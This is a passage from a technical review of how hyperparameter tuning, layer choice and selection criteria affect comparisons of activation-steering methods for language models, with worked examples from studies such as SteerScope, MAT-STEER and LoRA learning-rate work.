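The small search lowered accuracy by 0.31 points and detoxification by 0.75 points. It did not lower the third measure, which compares steered with unsteered answers to 200 prompts. AUSteer outperformed SADI with either search. Feng and colleagues report that a 100-sample search on one task takes about five minutes on a single GPU.

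The true cost of the small search may be even lower. Feng and colleagues describe the small search as using a validation set, but they name no such set for the full one. If the full search used the test items, some of its advantage is selection optimism. The difference in accuracy is also small compared with the standard error of the five-task average, which is about 0.9 points given the sizes of the test sets. (The error of the difference itself is smaller, because both versions answered the same questions.)

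A hundred samples are too few to find the best setting. To rank two settings correctly 95 per cent of the time, the validation split needs about

n = 2(1 − ρ)σ²·(1.645/Δ)²

responses, where Δ is again the true difference and ρ the correlation between their errors. For accuracies near 50 per cent, σ² is 0.25. With 100 questions and independent errors, the smallest difference that one can detect this reliably is about 12 points. With ρ = 0.8, which is plausible when similar settings answer the same questions, it is about 5.

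The small search worked because many settings were nearly as good as the best. On COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, accuracy varied by only about 1.5 points for α between 20 and 50 and k between 64 and 100. A search on 100 questions can find a region like that even if it can't identify the best setting within it. But the region varies by task. Across three models and seven tasks, the best α ranged from 8 to 100 and the best k from 2 to 100, so settings copied from another task could be far off.

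A validation split is large enough when the expected drop in score from choosing the wrong settings is small compared with the differences between methods that researchers want to report. A split of 100 responses may be enough for a method that works well across a broad range of settings, but it could lower the score of a method that works only in a narrow range of strengths by several points. That low score would partly reflect the size of the split.

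AxBench has five responses per strength and concept, but it would need about 195 to detect a difference of 0.1, assuming σ = 0.6 and independent errors. Choosing one strength for all 500 concepts would give 2,500 responses per strength, enough to detect a difference of 0.03. *Beyond Steering Vector* uses one fixed setting for all concepts, partly because tuning each concept separately can hide how sensitive a method is to its strength. But some concepts need a higher strength than others. An experimenter can combine the two approaches by using the pooled responses to reduce 14 strengths to two or three that work for most concepts, and then using each concept's five responses only to choose among those.

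## How unequal tuning changes a ranking

If an experimenter chooses settings on validation data and scores them once on new test items, the score is an unbiased measurement of those settings, but it may still be an unfair measurement of the method. Someone who tries 100 settings for one method and two for another will usually bring the first method closer to its own best, and so give it a higher test score. The settings chosen for the first method really do perform better, so more test data won't remove the gap. Selection optimism is a separate problem, in which noise makes a setting look better than it is.

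### The expected best of k settings

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, worked out how a method's expected score rises with the number of settings tried. Suppose the experimenter draws k settings at random and keeps the best, and let V be the score of one random setting. The probability that all k scores are at most v is P(V ≤ v)^k, and the probability that all of them are below v is P(V < v)^k. The difference is the probability that the best score is exactly v, so

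E[best of k] = Σ_v v·(P(V ≤ v)^k − P(V < v)^k)

If two identical methods have settings that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability, a method given one try has an expected score of 0.50, the average of the four scores. A method given four tries has an expected best score of about 0.72. Its best score is 0.8 with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 0.68. It is 0.6 with probability 0.25, 0.4 with probability 0.06 and 0.2 almost never.

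| Settings tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 14 | 0.80 |

If one method gets four tries and the other gets one, the method with four tries wins 65 per cent of the time, ties 25 per cent and loses 10 per cent. This example has no noise, so even perfect validation and test sets would give the same result.

Researchers can estimate this curve from a search they have already run by replacing each probability with the share of trials that scored at or below v. Fifty random trials give the curve for every k up to 50. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this estimate is biased downward, because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn more than once. If four trials scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the estimate for a search of four is 0.72, although the search found 0.8. Tang and colleagues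 derived an unbiased alternative. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. Bias that lowers both curves has little effect on a comparison, but a noisier estimate can easily put the wrong method ahead.

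Giving both methods the same number of tries, k, removes the unfairness, but the winner can still depend on k. Suppose one method scores 0.6 at every setting, while another scores 0.8 at a quarter of its settings and 0.2 at the rest. The first method has the higher expected best score for up to three tries, and the second overtakes it at four. Dodge and colleagues found this pattern when they ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression was ahead for budgets of fewer than ten trials, but the network overtook it at larger budgets.

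They found the same when they measured the budget in training time. They compared a text classifier that used simple word vectors with versions that used ELMo, an early language model, either frozen or trained further. The simple vectors were best for budgets under two hours, frozen ELMo for roughly six hours to a day, and further training for budgets such as ten days. An earlier paper had concluded that freezing ELMo was better, which was true for some budgets.

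### Where unequal tuning comes from

Unequal tuning usually results from ordinary decisions about which hyperparameters to search and which to leave fixed. Few papers report tuning their own method more thoroughly than the others.

| Form | Who usually gains | Steering example |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings for baselines | The new method | Running difference-in-means at α = 1 while searching over α for a new method |
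| Settings copied from a paper on another model | Methods tuned on the current model | Reusing an α from Llama 2 on a model with larger activations |
| A grid that misses a method's useful range | Every other method | Trying only strengths that are too high for SSV |
| One layer for all methods | Methods designed or trained for that layer | Fixing layer 20 because three of the methods were built there |
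| More settings to tune | The flexible method if the budget is large, the simple one if it is small | Searching over two hyperparameters of AUSteer and one of difference-in-means |
| More human attention | The inventors' own method | Rewriting the code of a new method five times and running the baselines once |

Copied settings can also inflate a baseline's score somewhat if the original paper chose them on the same test questions that the new paper uses. More often, though, a copied steering strength α is wrong for the new model.

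A poor grid of steering strengths can make a method look useless. At layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 model, SSV scored 0.001 on AxBench, against 0.178 for difference-in-means, probably because every strength on the grid was too high for SSV. When Yang and colleagues tested both methods at the same layer of the same model, SSV raised the concept grade by 0.71, more than twice the 0.31 for difference-in-means. However, SSV also lowered relevance by 0.54 and fluency by 0.35, compared with 0.27 and 0.26 for difference-in-means. The strengths may not explain all of the difference between the two papers, because Yang and colleagues also trained SSV on different data and included negative examples.

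An easy way to check for a poor grid is to see whether the best strength is the highest or lowest one tried. If it is, better values may lie outside the grid, and the experimenter should extend it before comparing methods.

### Untuned rivals in MAT-STEER

When Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues tested MAT-STEER, they ran the intervention baselines (ITI, ICV, NL-ITI and LITO) with the settings that the original papers had used for TruthfulQA. They chose settings for the other baselines, such as fine-tuning, using development data.

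The MAT-STEER paper reports a thorough hyperparameter search for its own method. The training loss has three weights, two of them set equal, and the search covered all 121 combinations of values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This search was repeated for open-ended tasks. The width of a kernel in the loss was also chosen on development data. A search over layers 10 to 22 led to layer 14 for Llama-3.1-8B, but the paper doesn't state whether each baseline had its own layer search or used a layer found for another method.

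ITI dates from 2023, before Llama 3.1, so its original settings came from other models. Using them on Llama 3.1 could understate ITI's performance on every test. ITI's settings can't have affected the comparison with fine-tuning, where MAT-STEER led the best baseline by 5.8 points on TruthfulQA, 1.7 on Toxigen and 2.8 on BBQ.

Settings chosen for truthfulness might also work poorly for toxicity and bias. If this were a large problem, the intervention baselines should fall further behind MAT-STEER on Toxigen and BBQ than on TruthfulQA. The best of them achieved 72 per cent of MAT-STEER's improvement on TruthfulQA, 70 per cent on Toxigen and 75 per cent on BBQ, so this rough check shows no sign of a large problem. The check can't detect a poor fit to the new model, which would reduce all three figures together.

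LITO was the strongest of these baselines on TruthfulQA, 3.3 points behind MAT-STEER, a gap small enough for tuning to matter. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues also tested MAT-STEER with individual terms of its loss removed, which is equivalent to setting their weights to zero. It scored 57.4 without the term that protects good activations and 58.1 without the term that limits how many vectors act at once, both below LITO's 58.6. MAT-STEER therefore beats LITO only with reasonable weights, and nobody knows how LITO would do after a search of the same size. The result supports the claim that a tuned MAT-STEER beats these methods at their published settings.

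### Strengths and layers in SteerScope

Yang and colleagues designed SteerScope to be a fair comparison but still had to tune its 23 methods and baselines unequally. Seventeen had 14 candidate strengths each, FLAS had five, and the two prompting baselines, LoRA, LoReFT and full fine-tuning had one each.

Testing only five strengths probably made little difference to FLAS. Its grid runs from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.5, and the best value on the smaller model was 2.5. The grid that most methods share has the same spacing around that value, with points at 2, 2.5 and 3. The best strengths reported for the other adjustable methods on that model also fall inside their grids. The best strength was 0.8 for difference-in-means, on a grid from 0.2 to 5, and 14 for RePS, on a grid from 2 to 50.

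Prompting had a more real disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues used one written instruction per concept and tried no alternatives. This can't explain why no activation method beat prompting without causing more side effects, since a better prompt would only have strengthened that finding. But it could affect a narrower result, A-PSR's lead of 0.10 over prompting in the combined score on the smaller model's English prompts. Wording alone can move scores by more than that. The second prompting baseline, a fixed sentence telling the model to include the concept, raised the concept grade by 0.77 and lowered relevance by 0.30, compared with 0.96 and 0.11 for the written instructions. Choosing among 14 written instructions might therefore have closed the gap, although A-PSR learns from the same instruction and might have improved too.

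In their hyperparameter search for AUSteer, Yang and colleagues varied only the strength and fixed the number of activations the method changes at 10, although the best number differs widely between models and tasks. SteerScope's result for AUSteer therefore probably understates what the method can do.

The choice of layer had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20 of both models, to match the layer that HyperSteer, FLAS and S-PSR (the single-layer version of A-PSR) used in training. Moving HyperSteer to another layer would have required retraining its network. But layer 20 is 77 per cent of the way through the smaller model, which has 26 layers, and only 48 per cent of the way through the larger one, which has 42.

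This could have lowered the scores of difference-in-means, linear probes, ReFT-r1 and other methods that work at any layer, mainly on the smaller model. In AxBench, difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 both scored about 0.12 lower at layer 20 of that model than at layer 10. It could not have lowered the scores of prompting, or of A-PSR, LoRA and LoReFT, which act at several or all layers. These methods' lead over difference-in-means on the smaller model is probably a little too large. A correction of about 0.12 would not reverse that lead, since difference-in-means gained only 0.22 in that test.

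The fixed layer also makes it harder to compare the two models. On the larger model, difference-in-means gained more and kept more of its effect in other languages. That may be because larger models are easier to steer, or because layer 20 is in the middle of the larger model and near the end of the smaller one. Testing the smaller model at layer 12 or 13 would help separate these explanations.

### What happened when other fields tuned everything

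Steering research is young, and few studies have retested a published ranking with equal tuning for every method. Researchers in other areas of machine learning have done this several times, and the claimed improvements have often shrunk or disappeared.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers in this field had reported improvements of more than 100 per cent over the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) gave each of 14 methods 50 rounds of automatic hyperparameter search with cross-validation, then trained each ten times with the best settings. On a dataset of bird photographs, networks trained with the contrastive loss found a correct nearest match 68.1 per cent of the time, more often than those trained with any of the newer methods. On the other two datasets, the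 contrastive loss was about three to four points behind the best method. Many papers had copied weak baseline numbers from one another. Some of those numbers seem to have come from an implementation that set the margin of another old method, the triplet loss, to 1, when the best value is near 0.1.

Some papers had also compared their method on a stronger network with older methods on a weaker one, and most had chosen settings using the test set. The study corrected these problems and the unequal tuning together, so we can't tell how much of the lost progress came from tuning alone.

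Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, re-ran old recommender systems on ten million film ratings and measured the typical error of a predicted rating. Other researchers had reported an error of 0.820 for Bayesian matrix factorisation, a standard method. With a careful setup, its error fell to 0.7633, slightly better than the best newer method's 0.7634. Adding ideas that were about ten years old lowered the error to 0.7485.

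A hyperparameter search may not be enough for a fair comparison, because it may cover the wrong range or leave out decisions that experienced users make without thinking, such as centring the data or stopping training early. Statistical tests don't reveal these problems, because they measure the variation within one setup. Rendle and colleagues show that the old ranking was unreliable. They don't establish a final ranking, and they accept that the newer methods might also improve with more care.

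Recent studies have found the same in language model training. An optimizer is the rule that updates a model's weights during training, and the usual one is AdamW. Several papers had claimed that their optimizer was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten alternatives on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. The largest speedup over AdamW was 1.4 times, and it fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. In a widely used training recipe for a small model, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. A paper that used this recipe as its baseline could report a twofold speedup for an optimizer no better than tuned AdamW.

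The optimizer Soap was originally compared with a separately tuned AdamW, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Soap's advantage over another optimizer, Mars, shrank when its learning rate was twice the best value.

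Careful tuning did not settle whether Mars is better than the optimizer Muon. Another benchmark from the same year ranked Mars higher, while Wen and colleagues ranked Muon higher. They suspect the difference came mostly from batch size, the amount of text per update, which was at least four times larger in their main experiments. Differences in how the two groups tuned learning rates may also have contributed.

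The evidence most closely related to steering is about LoRA, a frequent baseline in steering papers. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, examined 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. They compared nine variants with ordinary LoRA, searching a wide range of learning rates for every method. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the peak accuracies of all ten methods on mathematics problems were within 0.84 points of one another. On the other models and tasks, the gaps were at most about two points.

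The results for one variant, PiSSA, show how comparing methods at a single learning rate can produce almost any ranking. PiSSA differs from LoRA only in its starting values. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems for a model with 1 billion parameters.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.0006 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 |
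| Each at its best | 20.5 | 20.7 |

A paper that fixed the learning rate at 0.00002 would report PiSSA ahead of LoRA by 4.6 points, and one that fixed it at 0.0011 would report LoRA ahead by 4.3. Lee and colleagues trace this to the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the error changes as the weights move. In theory, the best learning rate falls as the curvature rises. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, PiSSA started with about ten times LoRA's curvature and needed a learning rate ten times lower. The best steering strength depends on a vector's length in a similar way.

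*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also found, in more than 3,000 experiments on 22 tasks, that LoRA with suitable settings matches or beats most of its variants. One variant, LoRA-One, may be an exception. Lee and colleagues mention that its inventors searched widely over learning rates and still reported an improvement of about 2 per cent.

These findings raise the question of whether LoRA was undertrained in the MAT-STEER experiments. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues trained it at a learning rate of 0.000005, while Yang and colleagues used 0.005 on their larger model, a thousand times higher. Lee and colleagues, using the same batch size as the MAT-STEER experiments, found that 0.0002 worked best on their mathematics task. The models, data and other settings differ, and Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues tuned their baselines on development data, so the low rate isn't necessarily a mistake.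 But they don't report the range of rates they tried, so readers can't rule out undertraining.

Equal tuning probably won't eliminate the differences between all steering methods. The LoRA variants train the same kind of update, so they may well reach the same best score. Prompting and steering with a sparse autoencoder feature have much less in common, and their AxBench scores differed by 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 2. Equal tuning is most likely to remove the differences between methods that all add one vector at one layer and differ only in how they compute it.

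### What counts as equal effort

Researchers who want to tune all methods equally have to decide what to equalise. Each definition suits some methods better than others.

| Equal in | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Trials | A few trials can cover one hyperparameter but not five |
| Compute | Methods that are cheap to adjust get many more trials |
| Number of hyperparameters tuned | Some hyperparameters matter much more than others |
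| Closeness to the best achievable score | It is expensive, and nobody can be sure of having reached it |

Giving every method the same number of trials favours simple methods. If each hyperparameter has three candidate values, a method with one hyperparameter has three possible settings and a method with five has 243. Fifteen trials are enough to test every setting of the first method but only about 6 per cent of the second's. Equal trials are arguably fair to users, who also have to find settings for a complicated method, but the resulting score is a poor measure of what that method can do.

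Giving each method equal compute allows more trials for some methods than for others. Changing the strength α of a difference-in-means vector requires only generating and grading new answers, while changing LoRA's learning rate also requires retraining. If training LoRA takes nine minutes and generating and grading answers takes one, an hour is enough to test 60 strengths but only six learning rates. Compute budgets also tend to leave out earlier training, such as that of a sparse autoencoder or HyperSteer's network.

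Counting tuned hyperparameters is the weakest of the four because it ignores which ones were tuned. In the LoRA study, tuning only PiSSA's batch size at a learning rate of 0.00002 gave at most 16.1 per cent, while tuning only the learning rate gave about 20.6 per cent at each of three batch sizes. Two papers could therefore both report one tuned hyperparameter and have results that differ by more than four points.

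Searching for each method's best achievable score comes closest to comparing the methods themselves. Wen and colleagues did this by changing one hyperparameter at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopping when no single change helped. This search could have missed the best combination, because changing two settings together might still have helped. A table of best scores also doesn't show how hard each was to find, and someone with little time for tuning may prefer a method that works at almost any steering strength.

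None of these definitions fits prompts well. A wording has no natural scale, so there is no grid to cover and no way to know when the search is complete. Ten instructions from the same language model may be near copies, so they may count as little more than one trial. Writing a prompt takes almost no compute, but a person can work for days to improve one. The number of possible wordings is practically unlimited, so nobody can find the best achievable prompt.

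A workable compromise is to give every method the same number of graded validation answers. Generating and grading answers is often the main expense, and an answer costs about the same whether a prompt or a vector produced it. If the experimenter tests difference-in-means at 14 strengths with 100 answers each, they can have a language model write 14 instructions for the prompting baseline and score each on the same 100 requests. LoRA would get 14 training configurations, with the extra training time reported separately.

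The curve from *Show Your Work* can show how each method's score depends on the search budget. The paper also uses the curve in reverse, to estimate how much searching a published score would have required. In one study the baselines appeared to have had too small a budget, and in another the result would have taken about 18 days of GPU time that the study did not report. The curve's formula assumes randomly chosen settings, so it should be used carefully with a hand-picked grid of strengths. For example, adding ten strengths that ruin the text lowers the curve even though the method hasn't changed.

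Tuning budgets do not account for how much attention people give each method. The inventors of a method know its weaknesses and will notice when a run has gone wrong, but they may know a baseline only from its published code. They can reduce this difference by first reproducing the baseline's published score and by asking its inventors to check the settings. Rendle and colleagues argue that reliable baselines require a community effort, with standard benchmarks and some reward for improving an old method's score. In the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, competitors gained from any improvement, including a better run of a known method. On one of the contest's datasets, the reported error of basic matrix factorisation fell from 0.909 to 0.899, about the size of improvement that took the leading competitors a year.

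### A cheaper search over layers

Equal tuning is easier to ask for when it takes less compute. One reason researchers fix a single layer is that testing every layer multiplies the number of runs. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to pick promising layers for difference-in-means before doing any steering.

Their measure is the discriminability index d′, which Braun had used to predict which datasets would steer well. It describes how cleanly the positive and negative training examples separate along the steering vector. Let μ be the midpoint between the two class averages and v the vector from the negative average to the positive one. Each training activation a gets a position on the line through both averages,

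κ = 2(a − μ)·v / ‖v‖²

so that the negative average is at −1 and the positive average at +1. Then

d′ = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √(½(var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻)))

where κ⁺ and κ⁻ are the positions of the positive and negative examples. The numerator is always 2, because of how κ is scaled, so d′ depends only on how widely the examples scatter around their averages. If the typical scatter is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the two groups hardly overlap. If it is 1, d′ is 2 and they overlap a good deal. The experimenter already has these activations from building the vector, so computing d′ at every layer needs no further runs of the model.

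Hundia and colleagues tested this on five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, and three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. For each behaviour they had 300 multiple-choice questions for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. The full search covered 22 layers with five strengths each, or 110 steered runs. The short searches used only the layer with the highest d′ (5 runs) or the three highest (15 runs). In all of them, validation accuracy decided the strength, and also the layer when there was more than one to choose from. They measured success as the share of the full search's improvement that the short search recovered:

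recovery = (accuracy with short search − unsteered accuracy) / (accuracy with full search − unsteered accuracy)

Across the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, the median recovery was 97 per cent with three layers and 83 per cent with one. The median loss in accuracy was 0.02 with three layers and 0.04 with one, which is one and two of the 50 test questions respectively.

Some results were worse than the median. In five of the 15 combinations, three layers recovered 75 per cent or less. On the hallucination questions, the Gemma model scored 0.32 without steering, 0.76 with the short search and 0.96 with the full search. On sycophancy, the Llama model did slightly worse with the short search than without steering, at 0.82 compared with 0.86, but even the full search reached only 0.88.

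In open-ended generation, the result depended on which tokens supplied the activations. Hundia and colleagues had each model write pairs of answers, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. They used 128 pairs for training, 32 for validation and 32 for testing. GPT-4o-mini graded the steered answers. They excluded any steering strength at which more than a few of the 32 answers were not fluent.

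| Activations taken from | Median recovery, one layer | Median recovery, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens of the answer, averaged | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the answer | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

They also tried using κ to tell whether steering had worked in a single finished output. In multiple-choice form, κ was almost always right for the three behaviours with a high d′ and close to chance for the other two. It was too unreliable to replace a judge in open-ended generation.

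d′ could make it practical to choose a layer for each method separately. Testing 14 strengths takes 42 runs at three layers, but 364 at all 26 layers of the smaller Gemma model. However, the study covers only difference-in-means. A layer that separates the training examples well along their difference of means may not be the best layer for ReFT-r1 or a sparse autoencoder. If d′ finds good layers for only one method, using it in a comparison is another form of unequal tuning.

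These scores from the study show how this could happen. They measure steering of the Gemma model towards hallucination in open-ended answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Activations taken from | 5 runs | 15 runs | 110 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens of the answer, averaged | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

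The last token before the answer is the best source with five runs each, but the average over the answer is better with 15 or 110. The averaged vector's lead over the last token of the answer is 0.58 with the smallest budget and 0.26 with the largest. Each score comes from only 32 answers, so the change in first place could be partly noise, but the drop from 0.74 to 0.24 is too large for noise to explain. Before relying on d′ in a comparison, an experimenter should run the full search for every method on one or two behaviours and check that the shortcut lowers all their scores by about the same amount.

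## What the search should maximise and where methods should be compared

A hyperparameter search returns the setting with the highest score, so its result depends on what the score rewards. Stronger steering usually produces more of the target behaviour but also does more damage to the model's other behaviour, so a search that rewards only the target behaviour will pick a higher strength than one that also counts the damage. The choice of score can therefore change which of two methods ranks higher, even if both use the same training data, grid and search budget.

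### Four ways to choose a strength

Let C(α) be the average score for the target behaviour on the validation data. The simplest rule takes the strength with the highest target score:

α* = argmax C(α)

Ding and colleagues used a version of this rule for multiple-choice questions. It is risky there because the test only compares the probabilities of the answer letters, so a steering strength that would turn free text into gibberish can still score well.

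A second rule maximises the average harmonic mean O of the grades for concept, relevance and fluency:

α* = argmax average O(α)

Under this rule, losing a point for relevance lowers an otherwise perfect answer's score as much as losing a point for concept. Because a single zero makes the whole score zero, the search will also favour answers that include at least some of the concept, even if they are worse in other ways. The score does not measure damage outside the three grades, such as to the model's mathematics.

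A third rule maximises the target score but sets a limit ε on some measure of damage D:

α* = argmax C(α), subject to D(α) ≤ ε

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit of this kind, with KL divergence as D. KL divergence measures how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities, and is zero if they don't change.

The last rule leaves the target score out and takes the largest strength at which the text's coherence K stays above a threshold τ:

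α* = max{α : K(α) ≥ τ}

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, used this rule for their baselines. Their method steers towards several attributes at once, such as cautious and concise, by rotating activations instead of adding a vector. They compared it with difference-in-means and with K-Steering, which follows the gradient of a trained classifier. For every combination of attributes, they used binary search to find each baseline's largest coherent strength between 1 and 32. Binary search tries the middle of the range, then continues in the upper half if the answers are coherent and in the lower half if they aren't. Eight steps narrow the range to a width of about 0.12, while an equally fine grid would need more than 250 trials.

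The rule works well if the target score keeps rising until coherence fails. If the score peaks earlier, the search goes past the peak and makes the method look worse than it is. One unlucky result at the first step can also rule out the upper half of the range.

The K-Steering results suggest that its steering strength was too low. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, it scored 4.10 out of 10 for single conversational tones, the same as the unsteered model. Its coherence was 90.9 out of 100, compared with 91.2 without steering. A method at its largest coherent strength should differ more from the unsteered model. Perhaps even a strength of 32 was too weak, or the search ended near the bottom of the range. The result is therefore weak evidence about what K-Steering can do on that model.

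The comparison with difference-in-means is more convincing because ORBIT's higher score did not come with less coherent text. For pairs of personality traits on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ORBIT scored 4.03 with a coherence of 89.0, and difference-in-means scored 2.50 with a coherence of 88.0. Difference-in-means might still have scored higher if its strength had been chosen to maximise the target score.

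### How the criterion can reverse a ranking

As an example, we use two invented methods, each tested at three steering strengths. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all answers at a given strength get the same grades and that grades can be fractions.

| Method | α | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.29 |
| A | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
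| A | 3 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| B | 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.52 |
| B | 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.20 |

The winner depends on what the search maximises:

| Criterion | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest concept grade | 1.9 at α = 3 | 1.5 at α = 3 | A |
| Highest harmonic mean | 1.33 at α = 2 | 1.52 at α = 2 | B |
| Highest concept grade with fluency of at least 1.4 | 1.4 at α = 2 | 1.2 at α = 2 | A |
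| Highest concept grade with fluency of at least 1.5 | 0.8 at α = 1 | 1.2 at α = 2 | B |

Raising the fluency limit from 1.4 to 1.5 changes the winner, because A then meets the limit only at its lowest strength. A paper that uses a limit should therefore also show results for a few nearby limits. In this example, the largest strength that satisfies each limit also has the highest concept grade, so the third and fourth rules select the same strengths.

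In Yang and colleagues' results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which method does better depends on whether one counts only the target behaviour or also the quality of the answers. On English prompts, RePS raised the concept grade by 1.39 and prompting raised it by 1.08. But RePS raised the harmonic mean by 0.88, less than the 1.03 for prompting, because RePS lowered relevance by 0.66 and prompting lowered it by only 0.04. Yang and colleagues had already chosen the strength of RePS to suit the harmonic mean, so a search for the highest concept grade could only have widened its lead on that measure.

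### Comparing whole curves

A researcher can avoid choosing a single strength by reporting results at every strength tested. Yang and colleagues did this in SteerScope's main comparison, which covers 23 methods and baselines on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They ran each adjustable method at every strength on its grid and plotted the concept grade against a composite of eleven side effects. These methods appear as curves, while prompting and fine-tuning appear as single points. Neither axis shows the strength α, so the methods can be compared even though α = 2 means something different for each.

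The eleven side effects fall into three groups:

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Quality of answers | Relevance to the request; fluency |
| Abilities | Knowledge (MMLU); language understanding (SuperGLUE); mathematics (MATH); following exact instructions (IFEval) |
| Safety and reliability | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA); two measures of social bias (BBQ); compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones (both JailbreakBench) |

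For each measure j where higher is better, the damage is

dⱼ = (unsteered score − steered score) / sⱼ

where sⱼ is the length of the scale, which is 2 for relevance and fluency and 1 for the rest. The sign is reversed for measures where lower is better. The composite is the plain average, (d₁ + … + d₁₁)/11, so 0.10 means that the measures got worse by a tenth of their scales on average.

Side effects generally grew with the concept grade on both models. A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, raised the concept grade by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. At low strengths, however, some methods improved the smaller model's MMLU score. This improvement disappeared or became a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, so it came from the particular direction and not from just any small disturbance.

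No activation method, at any strength, had both a higher concept grade and fewer side effects than prompting. But A-PSR reaches higher concept grades than prompting, and users can increase its strength by changing a number, which they can't do with a prompt. Someone who needs the strongest possible effect and can accept the side effects may still prefer A-PSR.

The composite gives all eleven measures equal weight, which is arbitrary. To check whether this mattered, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions. The next table shows how often prompting remained unbeaten, meaning that no other method had both a higher concept grade and a lower composite at any strength.

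| Random weights | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Every combination equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Mostly on a few measures | 88.61% | 92.07% |

Other methods can beat prompting on both counts, but mostly for someone who cares about only a few of the side effects. The test varies the weights but keeps the scores fixed, so it doesn't account for noise in the scores or for side effects outside the eleven.

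Any such average can also hide damage, because an improvement on one measure can cancel a loss on another. Suppose steering makes a model refuse more of everything. Compliance with harmful requests might fall by 0.2 and refusal of harmless ones rise by 0.2, and the composite would not change. In SteerScope, the ranking of methods by refusal of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other rankings. A reader who cares about one side effect should look at that effect's own curve.

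Only the tests of other languages and smaller training sets needed a single strength per method. Yang and colleagues chose it by the average harmonic mean on the evaluation prompts, which they acknowledge may make those scores somewhat optimistic. The main finding doesn't depend on this choice. Noise probably helped the activation methods in the main comparison, because most of them had 14 chances to beat prompting by luck. Even so, none beat it at equal weights.

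To compare two curves, one can set a limit on side effects, say 0.05, and compare the highest concept grade each method reaches below it. If the curves cross, the better method depends on the limit, so a paper should report where they cross. This approach takes many evaluations, because every strength needs the full set of tests. Yang and colleagues ran the more demanding tests on only 50 of their 500 concepts. A curve also shows what a method could do at the right strength, which a user still has to find.

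### One strength, fixed before conditions change

Ding and colleagues choose the fixed strengths in FaithSteer-BENCH with calibration questions from several datasets. With Pⱼ(α) for the average probability of the correct answer on dataset j, the chosen strength is

α* = argmax Quantile_q(P₁(α), …, P_J(α))

With q = 0.5, this is the strength with the best median. A lower q gives more weight to the datasets where the method does badly. If several strengths are almost tied, they prefer one whose neighbours also do well over an isolated peak, which is a sensible guard against picking a lucky result. They then keep the strength fixed and apply three tests, which they call gates:

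| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | Probability of the correct answer at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model; accuracy at least 0.05 higher; effect similar across questions (variance at most 0.020) |
| Utility | Accuracy on general tests at most 0.02 lower |
| Robustness | At least 80 per cent of the probability retained under the worst change of conditions |

For the last gate, Ding and colleagues change the prompts by adding a role for the model to play or a rule that conflicts with the steering, relabelling the options from letters to numbers, or encoding the question in Base64, which makes text look like random characters. They also rebuild the vectors from a small part of the training pairs.

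They report results on all three gates for difference-in-means and ITI on refusal, with four models. None of the eight combinations of method and model passed the control gate, and only one passed the robustness gate. The table shows the probabilities for difference-in-means. Its "Needed" column gives the larger of 0.70 and the unsteered probability plus 0.15.

| Model | Unsteered | Needed | Steered | Steered, Base64 | Share retained |
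|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
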